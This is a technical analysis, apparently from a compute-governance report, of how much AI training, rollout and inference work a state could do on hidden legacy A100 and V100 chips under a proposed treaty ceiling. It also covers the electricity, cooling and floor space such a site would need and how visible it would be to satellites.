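| Target run | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ | GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4 and the growth trend |

The stock consists of V100s and A100s equivalent to 570,000 H100s, and older chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei equivalent to another 160,000. The low end of its range is the sum of the lowest estimates for each kind of chip, and the high end is the sum of the highest. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the true figure is probably well inside the range. The range for duration comes from Epoch AI's analysis of how far training could scale by 2030.

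For the whole stock, the central values give:

(730,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ÷ 10²⁷ ≈ 2.2

### Four stocks of old chips

The table applies the reference run to the world's legacy stock, to China's, to a tenth of the world's, and to 10,000 A100s.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Share of Grok 4 | Share of a 10²⁷ run | Share of a 5 × 10²⁷ run | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
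|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 730,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 440% | 220% | 44% | 46 days |
| China | 113,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 67% | 34% | 7% | 10 months |
| A tenth of the world's stock | 73,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 44% | 22% | 4% | 15 months |
| 10,000 A100s | 3,150 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 29 years |

The world figure is only an upper limit, because thousands of owners in dozens of countries hold these chips, and about a fifth of the computing power is in chips that never left Google's or Amazon's control or that are in public supercomputers. Across the full range of estimates for the stock of chips, the upper limit runs from 1.2 × 10²⁷ to 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

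China's stock of older chips consists of about 300,000 A100s and A800s, 60,000 V100s and 40,000 of Huawei's original Ascend 910s. Together, they are about as fast as Huawei's modern data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. That site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 105,000 H100-equivalents. China could not secretly use the whole stock, because many of the chips are in commercial service. If it hid a tenth of them, they would perform 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is about 3% of a 10²⁷ FLOP run but more than GPT-4's estimated total.

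It is a lot to assume that a single state could hide a tenth of the world's stock. That share equals about 230,000 A100s, or nearly two-thirds of the computing power of China's legacy chips. Europe has an estimated 85,000 A100s, which is far too few. Probably only the United States and China own enough old chips to hide that many.

A smaller stock of 10,000 A100s would be easier to buy and conceal. It would supply about half of GPT-4's training compute in 100 days, but it would need 29 years to match GPT-6 Astra's, which is longer than any chip of this age would last.

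#### Why these shares are probably too high

If slow links cut utilisation by a third, as they could for a large sparse model on A100s, a tenth of the world's stock would deliver about 15% of a 10²⁷ run instead of 22%.

New chips perform much better at this kind of work. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that NVIDIA trained a sparse model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300 chips at 1,060 trillion FLOP/s per chip. An A100 at 35% utilisation delivers 109 trillion FLOP/s, so one GB300 did the work of about ten A100s. Without interruptions, NVIDIA's cluster would perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, half as much as 230,000 A100s.

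A developer also needs compute for experiments before the final run. In 2024, most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than twice the world's legacy stock. The reference run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 334,000 H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of what OpenAI was using.

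A secret project could skip some of this work by copying published methods. But it would still have to test them on unusual hardware, and any time its chips spent on experiments would delay the main run. If experiments took half of the 100 days, a tenth of the world's stock would deliver 11% of a 10²⁷ run.

### Which input moves the answer most

Starting from the 22% that a tenth of the world's stock could deliver, the table changes one input at a time.

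| Input changed | Share at the unfavourable end | Share at the favourable end | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's legacy stock | 12% | 45% | 3.7 |
| Utilisation | 12% | 25% | 2 |
| Duration | 13% | 60% | 4.5 |
| Size of the target run | 4% | 44% | 10 |

The estimated share depends most on the size of the frontier run, so a reliable compute figure for one leading model would narrow the estimate more than better data on how many A100s have survived. The share ranges from under 1% if every input is at its unfavourable end to about 280% if every input is at its favourable end.

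The share of the world's stock that a state hides matters as much as the target. Hiding a hundredth instead of a tenth would reduce the result from 22% to 2%. That share depends on how well inspectors can count the chips, and there is no sales record or failure study from which to estimate it.

Unlike the other inputs, the length of the training run is up to the state. Epoch AI finds that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Companies eventually do better by starting a new run, because chips and algorithms keep improving and budgets keep growing. A state with a fixed hidden stock of chips would gain only the better algorithms by restarting, so it might reasonably run for longer than nine months. A longer run would use more electricity, wear out more chips and give inspectors more time to find the site.

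### How many chips each target takes

The formula can also be solved for the number of chips that a run of a given size needs. The table does this for the reference run. The last column compares the number of A100s needed with the 1.7 million that probably still work.

| Target | FLOP | A100s | V100s | Share of working A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required under the draft agreement | 10²² | 11 | 27 | Under 0.001% |
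| Prohibited under the draft agreement | 10²⁴ | 1,060 | 2,650 | 0.06% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4,200 | 10,600 | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5,300 | 13,200 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 21,200 | 52,900 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 530,000 | 1.3 million | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra (rounded up) | 10²⁷ | 1.06 million | 2.65 million | 62% |
| Growth trend, end of 2026 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5.3 million | 13.2 million | 310% |

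The estimate for gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, comes from Scher and colleagues.

V100s could supply a much smaller share of a frontier run than A100s. The 300,000 that probably still work would perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, enough for several runs on GPT-4's scale but less than a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4. Their low utilisation in practice would reduce this further.

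The largest group of chips that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored, 16 H100-equivalents, would perform 4.8 × 10²² FLOP in the reference run, nearly five times the level at which a run needs approval. It could pass that level within weeks, but it would take 5.7 years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too long to be practical unless several groups were used together.

### Small against the frontier, large against a ceiling

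A current frontier run is about 1,000 times larger than the run that the draft agreement would prohibit, so a reserve of old chips could deliver a small share of a frontier run and still exceed the prohibited amount. A tenth of the world's legacy stock would deliver 22% of a frontier run, which is 220 times the prohibited amount. A reserve of 10,000 A100s would deliver 0.9% of a frontier run, or 9 times the prohibited amount.

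The comparison with a fixed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is also far less uncertain, because the ceiling is known exactly. Suppose that the world's legacy stock is only 400,000 H100-equivalents. If a state hid a tenth of it and ran those chips at 20% utilisation for two months, they would perform 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 42 times the ceiling. On the same assumptions, even a hundredth of the stock would perform about four times the ceiling. Uncertainty about old chips therefore has little effect on whether they could break the ceiling, provided that a state could hide several thousand H100-equivalents.

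Which standard is more useful depends on what the treaty's members fear. Without a treaty, a state training on old chips would compete with companies that use far more compute and would fall further behind each year. Under a treaty, everyone else would have to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP, so the same state could train far larger models than they could.

A secret run with 22% of GPT-6 Astra's compute would not necessarily produce the best model, because models such as Astra would already exist. It would need better algorithms or more time to surpass Astra. If better algorithms continued to cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 or 3 a year, they would make up the difference about 1.4 to 2.2 years after Astra's release. A treaty that restricted research would lengthen that period.

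### A shrinking share of world compute

Each accelerator generation's share of total computing power falls quickly. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's Volta and Ampere generations made up 99% of the computing power of its installed data-center chips at the end of 2022, but only 23% two years later. Few of the old chips had disappeared, but newer Hopper chips had overtaken them in total computing power.

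Epoch AI's world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents dates from 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The true figure was probably closer to 20 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's compute, which implies a world total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's study of smuggling puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at about 3% of the world total, which implies about 22 million.

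*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) also gives a figure of about 20 million for mid-2026, but that is a count of chips. The total in H100-equivalents would be higher, since most chips sold recently are faster than an H100.

By November 2026, Epoch AI reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Multiplying 20 million by 2.6 gives about 52 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026. The legacy stock of 730,000 would be 1.4% of that, or 0.8% to 2.9% across the stock's full range.

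These percentages are approximate, because the world total from Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds and doesn't subtract chips that have been retired.

#### China's share

Old chips make up a larger share of China's compute than of the world's. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about a third of China's total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million. China's legacy stock would be nearly 6% of that, compared with less than 4% for the world at the same date.

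The smuggled chips are a potential reserve with almost six times the computing power of the legacy chips. In the reference run they would perform 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP (range 0.9 to 4.8 × 10²⁷), about twice the compute of GPT-6 Astra. Smugglers also have good reason to avoid leaving records. In China's case, a search for hidden chips that concentrated on old models could therefore miss most of the compute.

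#### The projection to 2030

Old chips' share will keep falling as long as companies keep buying new ones. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before NVIDIA's next generation.

The table projects the world total at growth rates of 2.5 and 1.5 times a year. It assumes legacy chips fail at a constant rate of one per nine chip-years, which removes about a tenth of them each year.

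| End of year | Legacy stock (H100-equivalents) | World total at 2.5 times a year | Legacy share | World total at 1.5 times a year | Legacy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 730,000 | 52 million | 1.4% | 52 million | 1.4% |
| 2027 | 650,000 | 130 million | 0.5% | 78 million | 0.8% |
| 2028 | 580,000 | 325 million | 0.2% | 117 million | 0.5% |
| 2029 | 520,000 | 810 million | 0.06% | 176 million | 0.3% |
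| 2030 | 470,000 | 2.0 billion | 0.02% | 263 million | 0.2% |

The faster path may not be achievable. Two billion H100-equivalents would draw about 960 gigawatts at the efficiency of GB200 chips, before counting cooling and other equipment. Satariano and colleagues report a forecast of about 200 million chips by the end of 2028. That is also below the faster path unless the average chip by then is equivalent to more than 1.6 H100s, which is quite possible.

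Legacy accelerators' share of the world total falls so fast in the table mainly because the total grows. A treaty might end that growth by stopping the production of new chips. If the total stayed at 52 million, legacy accelerators would still make up 0.9% of it in 2030.

Frontier runs could also become much larger by 2030. Epoch AI calculated that the 1 to 5 gigawatt data-center campuses companies were already planning would support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In 100 days, a tenth of the legacy chips surviving in 2030 would perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is between 0.05% and 1.4% of such a run but 140 times the proposed ceiling.

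## Inference, reinforcement learning and data processing on old chips

The estimates so far assume that a state would train directly on its old chips. A state that also had newer chips might gain more by keeping those for training and using the old ones for supporting work, which is mostly running a model rather than updating it. Generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and old accelerators lag less in bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. In the best case, 10,000 A100s could do the work of about 6,100 H100s, nearly twice as many as a comparison of arithmetic speed would give.

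The newer chips could be part of the same hidden reserve, as China's smuggled chips might be. Old chips could also help a state cheat even if it declares them. The state could run its public AI services on the old chips and hide the newer chips that those services would otherwise need.

### Jobs that need few connections between chips

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which they call pre-training, and then improve it with reinforcement learning and other methods. Several jobs around these stages need little communication between chips:

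- Generating rollouts for reinforcement learning. Each copy of the model works on its own problems, sends back its attempts as text and occasionally receives updated parameters.
- Producing synthetic data, such as worked solutions that a large model writes for a smaller one to learn from.
- Filtering data, in which a small model scores documents so that developers can discard the poor ones.
- Running evaluations, which test a model's abilities, and research agents, which write code and carry out experiments.

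Only the chips that hold one copy of the model need fast links to each other, and they often fit in a single server. Running a 16-bit model takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter instead of the 16 needed for training, so one 80 GB A100 can hold a model with about 30 billion parameters. A broken chip stops only one copy. Slow links between servers and frequent failures, two of the main obstacles to training on old chips, therefore matter much less for running a model.

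### Why writing text depends on memory bandwidth

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

During prefill, a chip can read a parameter from memory once and use it for every token in the prompt, so arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. On an H100, this holds for prompts longer than about 256 tokens, according to *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026). *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that an A100 used more than 70% of its peak arithmetic speed on prompts above about 4,000 tokens, while about 97% of its memory bandwidth went unused.

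Decode has the opposite problem. To write one token for one request, the chip must read every parameter and perform about two FLOP with each. A 16-bit parameter occupies 2 bytes, so the work comes to one FLOP per byte. An A100 could perform 153 FLOP in the time it takes to read that byte (312 trillion ÷ 2,039 billion). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting limit:

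maximum tokens per second for one request = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model in memory

An 80 GB A100 can read 2,039 GB from memory each second. To generate a token for a single request, it must read all the model's weights, which take up 14 GB for a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters. This limits the chip to 2,039 ÷ 14 ≈ 146 tokens a second, although its arithmetic units could handle about 22,000. In a simulation for *SPAD* (2025), removing nearly a fifth of an H100's cores slowed decode, the stage of inference that generates tokens, by only about 2%.

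Operators use more of a chip's arithmetic capacity by answering many requests together. The chip reads each parameter once per step for the whole group, so with 100 requests it does about 100 FLOP per byte read. An A100 reaches its arithmetic limit at roughly 153 simultaneous requests and an H100 at roughly 295. But each request has its own cache of intermediate results for the text so far, and the chip must reread that cache for every new token. When the texts are long, memory bandwidth can therefore remain the bottleneck even with many requests.

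| | V100 | A100, 40 GB | A100, 80 GB | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic speed, relative to an H100 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Memory bandwidth, relative to an H100 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Bandwidth ratio ÷ arithmetic ratio | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1 |
| FLOP possible per byte read | 139 | 201 | 153 | 295 |

When bandwidth is the bottleneck, counting by arithmetic speed understates the value of V100s and 80 GB A100s by about half. The 1.7 million A100s that probably still work would be worth 0.8 to 1.0 million H100s by bandwidth, compared with 540,000 by arithmetic speed. The gap is smaller against some newer chips. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) describes an H100 model with faster memory and slower arithmetic than the standard H100. An 80 GB A100 has 52% of that model's bandwidth and 37% of its arithmetic speed.

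That correction doesn't apply to data filtering, because a model that reads a long document and writes a short verdict spends most of its time in prefill. Old chips can still filter data well. An A100 running an 8-billion-parameter model at 70% of peak speed could read about 13,600 tokens a second. At that rate, 10,000 A100s could screen 20 trillion tokens, the amount NVIDIA used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, in under two days.

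### Measured speeds and costs

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tests single requests on 80 GB A100s and H100s, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four text lengths. It reports each chip's speed as a share of the limit set by its memory bandwidth. Assuming the H100 was the standard version, these shares imply that the A100 was 0.62 to 0.84 times as fast, with a median of 0.64, slightly above the bandwidth ratio of 0.61. The A100 reached only 19% to 42% of its limit and the H100 19% to 31%, so delays other than memory bandwidth took up most of the time on both chips.

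Rollouts run in large groups, where arithmetic speed matters more. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much more by comparing two other NVIDIA chips, the H800 and the H20. The H20 has high bandwidth but less than half the A100's arithmetic speed. Dividing each chip's rental price by its cost per token shows that an H20 generated rollouts about 95% as fast as an H800 but trained only 11% as fast.

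Published specifications for the H800 vary, putting the H20's arithmetic speed at 15% to 20% of the H800's and its bandwidth at 120% to 200%. The measured 95% is below the bandwidth ratio but much closer to it than to the arithmetic ratio. If the same pattern holds for the A100, it would generate rollouts about half as fast as an H100.

Whether the A100 is also cheaper to use depends on its hourly price. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) ran Mixtral 8x7B, a sparse model, on two A100s and measured up to 2,347 tokens a second at $0.87 per million tokens, which implies a price of about $3.67 an hour per chip. GMI Cloud's *NVIDIA A100 in 2026* (2026) lists the H100 at $2.00 an hour. An A100 that does half as much work would have to cost less than $1.00 an hour to be cheaper for the same work. GMI Cloud rents out H100s but not A100s, so it has an interest in favoring the H100, but its H100 price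 is a real offer. A state that already owns the old chips would pay no rent, so the costs of electricity and staff would matter more.

### Experiments with rollouts on separate hardware

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the same chips alternate between generating rollouts and training on them. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, one group of chips generates rollouts while another trains the model, so the two groups can be different types of chips in different places.

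*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that most resembles a scattered reserve. The team started with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. A central cluster did the training, and volunteers connected over the internet generated rollouts on a mixture of GPUs. Sending 62 GB of updated parameters to the volunteers took 14 minutes on average. A full batch of checked rollouts was ready 22 to 29 minutes after each update arrived. A training step took 21 or 22 minutes, and because the volunteers had already prepared data for the next step, the training chips were rarely idle.

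The finished model scored 78.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition and 67.8% on a programming test, compared with 76.6% and 66.1% for QwQ-32B. Its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. The small gains may be weak evidence of what the volunteers' hardware can do, since QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

Other researchers have used chips with specifications close to those of legacy accelerators. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, kept training on H800s and generated rollouts on three kinds of chip:

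- A Huawei chip rated at 313 trillion FLOP/s and 1,935 GB/s, almost the same as an 80 GB A100
- A chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX rated at 96 trillion FLOP/s and 800 GB/s, a little below a V100
- H800s

At the listed hourly prices, the two slower chips offered 1.7 and 2.2 times as much bandwidth per dollar as the H800, but 6% and 12% less arithmetic. When 16 of each slower chip generated the rollouts without any H800s, the system produced more tokens per dollar than with any mixture that included H800s. It gave long attempts to the chips best suited to them and kept the others busy with short ones, which raised output by up to 48% over the best existing method. Over 30 rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter model, rewards closely matched those from ordinary synchronous training. The ratings did not fully predict speed, since on short texts the Iluvatar chip was faster than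 the Huawei chip despite having less than half its bandwidth.

Yan and colleagues found a similar benefit from matching each job to a suitable chip. By using H20s to generate rollouts and H800s to train, they processed 1.31 to 1.50 times as many tokens as they did with H800s alone on the same budget.

Mixed hardware also needs suitable software. *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 24 A100s and 40 smaller GPUs, with simulated connections between cities as slow as 0.9 gigabits a second. Its system planned which chip should do which task and averaged 3.17 times the throughput of existing systems. Much of that gain comes from how poorly standard software handles mixed chips, so a state using that software unchanged would lose much of its reserve's value. *CTRL* (2026) shows that a simpler arrangement still works, with both rollouts and training on the same four A800s.

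Researchers have divided ordinary inference in the same way. The Splitwise system ran prefill on H100s and decode on A100s, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). *GreenLLM* (2024) uses a similar division to reduce carbon emissions by keeping old GPUs in service. It also tries having a small model on an old GPU draft text and a larger model on a new GPU check it.

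### How much training compute goes to rollouts

Rollouts take up most of the time in reinforcement learning, and their share grows with the length of the answers:

- At least 50% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four A40 GPUs, according to *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026)
- Up to 70% of computing resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, according to *SortedRL* (2026)
- 81% and 87% in the main reinforcement-learning stage for the two models in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026)
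- 84% for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model at up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 or more, according to *History Rhymes* (2025)

The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements of 70%, 85% and over 90%. A central value of 85% seems reasonable for a model that writes long answers.

These figures are mostly shares of time, and the share of FLOP can be much lower. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, while training on it takes six. If a model trained once on every token it generated, rollouts would account for a quarter of the FLOP. In INTELLECT-2, however, rollouts took about 4.5 times as much compute as training, partly because the team discarded problems on which every attempt received the same score. The model could learn nothing from comparing those attempts.

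Reinforcement learning's share of the total varies even more. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek used 100,000 H800-hours of reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. That was equal to 3.75% of the pre-training compute. If rollouts took 85% of the reinforcement learning compute, they made up about 3% of the two stages combined.

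At the other extreme, the CantoneseLLM team spent 1,697 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning and 327 on all other training. Rollouts took about 70% of the total, but that total excludes pre-training because the project started from existing models. If a developer split its chip time equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and rollouts took the same share of reinforcement learning, they would take about 42% of the combined time.

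### How many newer chips the A100s would release

Suppose a state has 20,000 hidden H100s and divides their time equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning. If rollouts take 85% of the reinforcement learning time, they occupy the equivalent of 8,500 H100s and leave 11,500 for training. The state then adds 10,000 A100s with 80 GB of memory and uses them only for rollouts. The last column shows what the H100s freed from rollouts would contribute in the reference run.

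| What limits the rollouts | H100s replaced by one A100 | H100s released | Extra training in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth alone | 0.61 | 6,100 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Both bandwidth and arithmetic | 0.5 | 5,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Arithmetic alone | 0.32 | 3,200 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

In the middle case, the state would have 16,500 H100s for training instead of 11,500. The extra 5,000 would add 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 60% more than the A100s could contribute by training directly and 15 times the proposed limit for a single run.

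The gain depends on having enough rollouts to generate. With DeepSeek-R1-Zero's proportions, rollouts would occupy only about 600 of the 20,000 H100s, and 1,200 A100s could generate them all. The other 8,800 A100s would need other work, such as writing synthetic data, running research agents or serving the public, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

A state with no newer chips would gain much less. It could generate rollouts on V100s and train on A100s, but this would barely improve efficiency because a V100 is behind an 80 GB A100 by similar ratios in both memory bandwidth (44% of the A100's) and arithmetic speed (40%). Dividing the work this way would still avoid the hardest parts of large-scale training on V100s, including the risk of instability in FP16.

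### What could cancel the advantage

The A100's lack of FP8 support could remove the bandwidth advantage. An H100 can store a model's parameters in FP8 and read half as many bytes per token as it would in a 16-bit format. If the A100 keeps them in 16 bits, it falls from 0.61 of an H100 to about 0.30. It could instead store them as 8-bit integers, and GMI Cloud notes that an 80 GB A100 can hold a 70-billion-parameter model that way. But the rollouts would then come from a slightly different model than the one being trained, which would add to the rounding mismatch that Qi and colleagues found destabilises reinforcement learning.

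Very large models are poorly suited to old servers. Nemotron 3 Ultra's 550 billion parameters occupy 1.1 TB at 16 bits, which would require 14 A100s with 80 GB each or 35 V100s with 32 GB each, not counting caches. At 8 bits, the model would fit in one eight-chip A100 server with 90 GB to spare. Spreading a model over more chips also wastes some of their speed. In the Mixtral test, going from two A100s to four increased output by only a third and raised the cost per token by half.

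Large models also take longer to send. Sending 1.1 TB would take about four hours at INTELLECT-2's rate of 590 megabits a second, and just over seven minutes over a 20-gigabit link like the one between Li and colleagues' clusters. Updates take some time even over fast links. Yan and colleagues spent 13.5% of their training time updating parameters when rollouts and training ran on different kinds of chip, compared with 1.9% on H800s alone.

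While an update is on its way, the old chips keep generating rollouts with an outdated version of the model. Training on such stale rollouts reduces accuracy, according to He and colleagues. Jaghouar and colleagues found no loss with rollouts up to four steps old, but they tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with short texts. A four-hour delay would span about 11 training steps of the length used for INTELLECT-2, well beyond what they tested.

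Slow chips can add to the delay because a few rollouts are much longer than the rest. In the larger CantoneseLLM run, rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the time. A state could give the longest problems to its newer chips, as Li and colleagues did, but that would leave fewer of those chips for training.

The case for the V100 is weaker than for the A100 because these reinforcement-learning experiments include no reported results for it. The Iluvatar chip has similar ratings to the V100, but its makers still support it, while a V100 would need old software and specially written code to run new models.

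## Electricity, cooling and floor space

An A100's maximum power is 400 watts and an H100's is 700, but it takes about three A100s to match one H100. Old chips need two to three times as much electricity for the same work, which makes a large site more expensive to run and easier to find. The extra power matters much less at the scale of the proposed treaty limit. A site that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the reference run would need only 1.1 megawatts with A100s or 1.5 with V100s, and sites that small are hard to tell from ordinary commercial buildings.

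### Power for the same computing speed

A chip's rated power leaves out the processors, memory, fans and network cards around it, so it is fairer to compare complete servers. NVIDIA (2018) lists 3,500 watts for the DGX-1, a server with eight V100s. Together, those chips provide 1.01 H100-equivalents at 16 bits, which gives 3,500 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 3,460 watts per H100-equivalent. The table shows the same calculation for four other systems, with the results multiplied by 1.3 to include power used by the rest of the site.

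| System | Chips | Maximum power | Watts per H100-equivalent | With site overhead | Relative to the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 | 8 V100s | 3.5 kW | 3,460 | 4,500 | 2.7 |
| DGX-2 | 16 V100s | 10 kW | 4,950 | 6,430 | 3.9 |
| DGX A100 | 8 A100s | 6.5 kW | 2,580 | 3,350 | 2.0 |
| DGX H100 | 8 H100s | 10.2 kW | 1,275 | 1,660 | 1 |
| GB200 rack | 72 Blackwell chips | 150 kW | 820 | 1,070 | 0.6 |

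The GB200 figure comes from NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, which gives 1.2 MW for a group of eight racks. That figure probably includes some network and management equipment that the other rows leave out, so the newest chips may be slightly more efficient than the table implies. The DGX-2 has twice as many V100s as the DGX-1 but needs nearly three times the power (NVIDIA, 2018). Its 12 switch chips and larger memory may explain part of the difference. The V100 calculations below use the DGX-1.

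The overhead of 1.3 is an assumption. In a design for 1,016 H100s, NVIDIA (2023) attributes about 90% of the heat to the servers, so switches, storage and management equipment add about 11% to the servers' power. An overhead of 1.3 then allows cooling and power conversion to add about 17% to the combined power of all this equipment, and they could easily add more in an old server room.

The site figures in this section could be about 10% to 33% too high, because real systems may draw less than their servers' maximum. Pilz and colleagues put Summit's power requirement at 13 MW, or 470 watts for each of its V100s, compared with 570 watts in this section's calculation. They estimate 300 MW for the 200,000 Hopper chips in Colossus, or 1,500 watts each instead of 1,660. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that a site draws about twice its chips' rated power, gives 800 watts per A100 instead of 1,060.

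Operators can also run chips more slowly to save electricity. An early NVIDIA datasheet for the V100 advertises up to 80% of the chip's performance at half the power. The rest of the server would still draw as much power as before, so a DGX-1's total draw would fall from 3,500 to about 2,300 watts, and its power per H100-equivalent by at most 18%.

### A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents

It would take about 31,700 A100s, in nearly 4,000 servers, to supply 10,000 H100-equivalents. The servers would draw 25.8 MW and the whole site 33.5 MW. Over a year of continuous use:

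33.5 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 293,000 MWh

At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill would be about $23 million. A 100-day run would cost $6.4 million.

| For 10,000 H100-equivalents | V100 | A100 | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 79,100 | 31,700 | 10,000 | 3,960 |
| Site power | 45 MW | 33 MW | 17 MW | 11 MW |
| Annual electricity bill | $32 million | $23 million | $12 million | $7.5 million |
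| Racks, at up to 12 kW each | 3,300 | 4,000 | 1,250 | Not possible |
| Floor area at that density | 8,200 m² | 9,900 m² | 3,100 m² | Not possible |
| Racks, at up to 41 kW each | 900 | 660 | 310 | Not possible |
| Floor area at that density | 2,200 m² | 1,700 m² | 800 m² | Not possible |

The A100s would cost about $12 million a year more to run than H100s. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, so a state that already had the A100s could pay for the extra electricity for many years before it had spent as much as the H100s would cost. A commercial cloud provider has more reason to replace its A100s, because it competes on price and could put newer chips in the same space.

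The floor areas assume 2.5 m² per rack, including aisles. A rack of the size NVIDIA recommends takes up about 1 m² of this. Switches, storage, cooling plant and electrical equipment would need extra room.

### Cooling in ordinary server rooms

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. NVIDIA's guide to the DGX A100 lists a heat output equal to the server's full 6.5 kW and an airflow of 840 cubic feet (24 m³) a minute with the fans at 80%. The servers in the 31,700-chip example would together move about 94,000 m³ of air a minute.

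Most traditional rented facilities can cool only 10 to 12 kW per rack, according to IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA HGX Platform* (2025), a vendor's guide, compared with the 120 to 140 kW and liquid cooling that a GB200 rack requires. An operator can stay within a low limit by leaving racks partly empty. NVIDIA's H100 design guide allows one, two or four servers per rack, at 10.2, 20.4 or 40.8 kW, and describes using more floor space to make up for limited cooling. *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD* (Tierney, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) likewise lets owners of A100 clusters change the number of servers per rack to suit the building.

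A100s and V100s therefore suit buildings that could not take a GB200 rack, but so do H100s. An ordinary rack with a 12 kW limit could hold one DGX H100, which draws 10.2 kW, but not two DGX A100s, which together draw 13 kW. The rack could therefore hold eight chips of either type, and the H100s would do three times as much work. Some newer servers are only slightly over this limit. The B300 edition of NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a standard rack that holds four of these recent Blackwell servers and draws about 56 kW, or 14 kW per server.

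Spreading servers out also makes them harder to connect. NVIDIA's H100 guide limits the cables between servers and their first switch to 50 metres and recommends no more than 30 for the best performance. An A100 cluster that filled 9,900 m² would need careful planning to keep its cables short, and it would be at a disadvantage to H100s in the same rooms because it would need more racks.

### How visible a site is from outside

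Published research on finding undeclared data centers relies mainly on their cooling equipment and electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW that nobody has deliberately hidden, and that detection becomes much harder below that. They describe what changes with size:

- **At 10 MW**, sites typically use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The site itself can fit in about 2,000 m². Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so cooling towers beside such a small building stand out.
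- **At 1 MW**, air-cooled chillers are enough. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices use the same equipment.
- **At 0.1 MW**, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of US commercial buildings.

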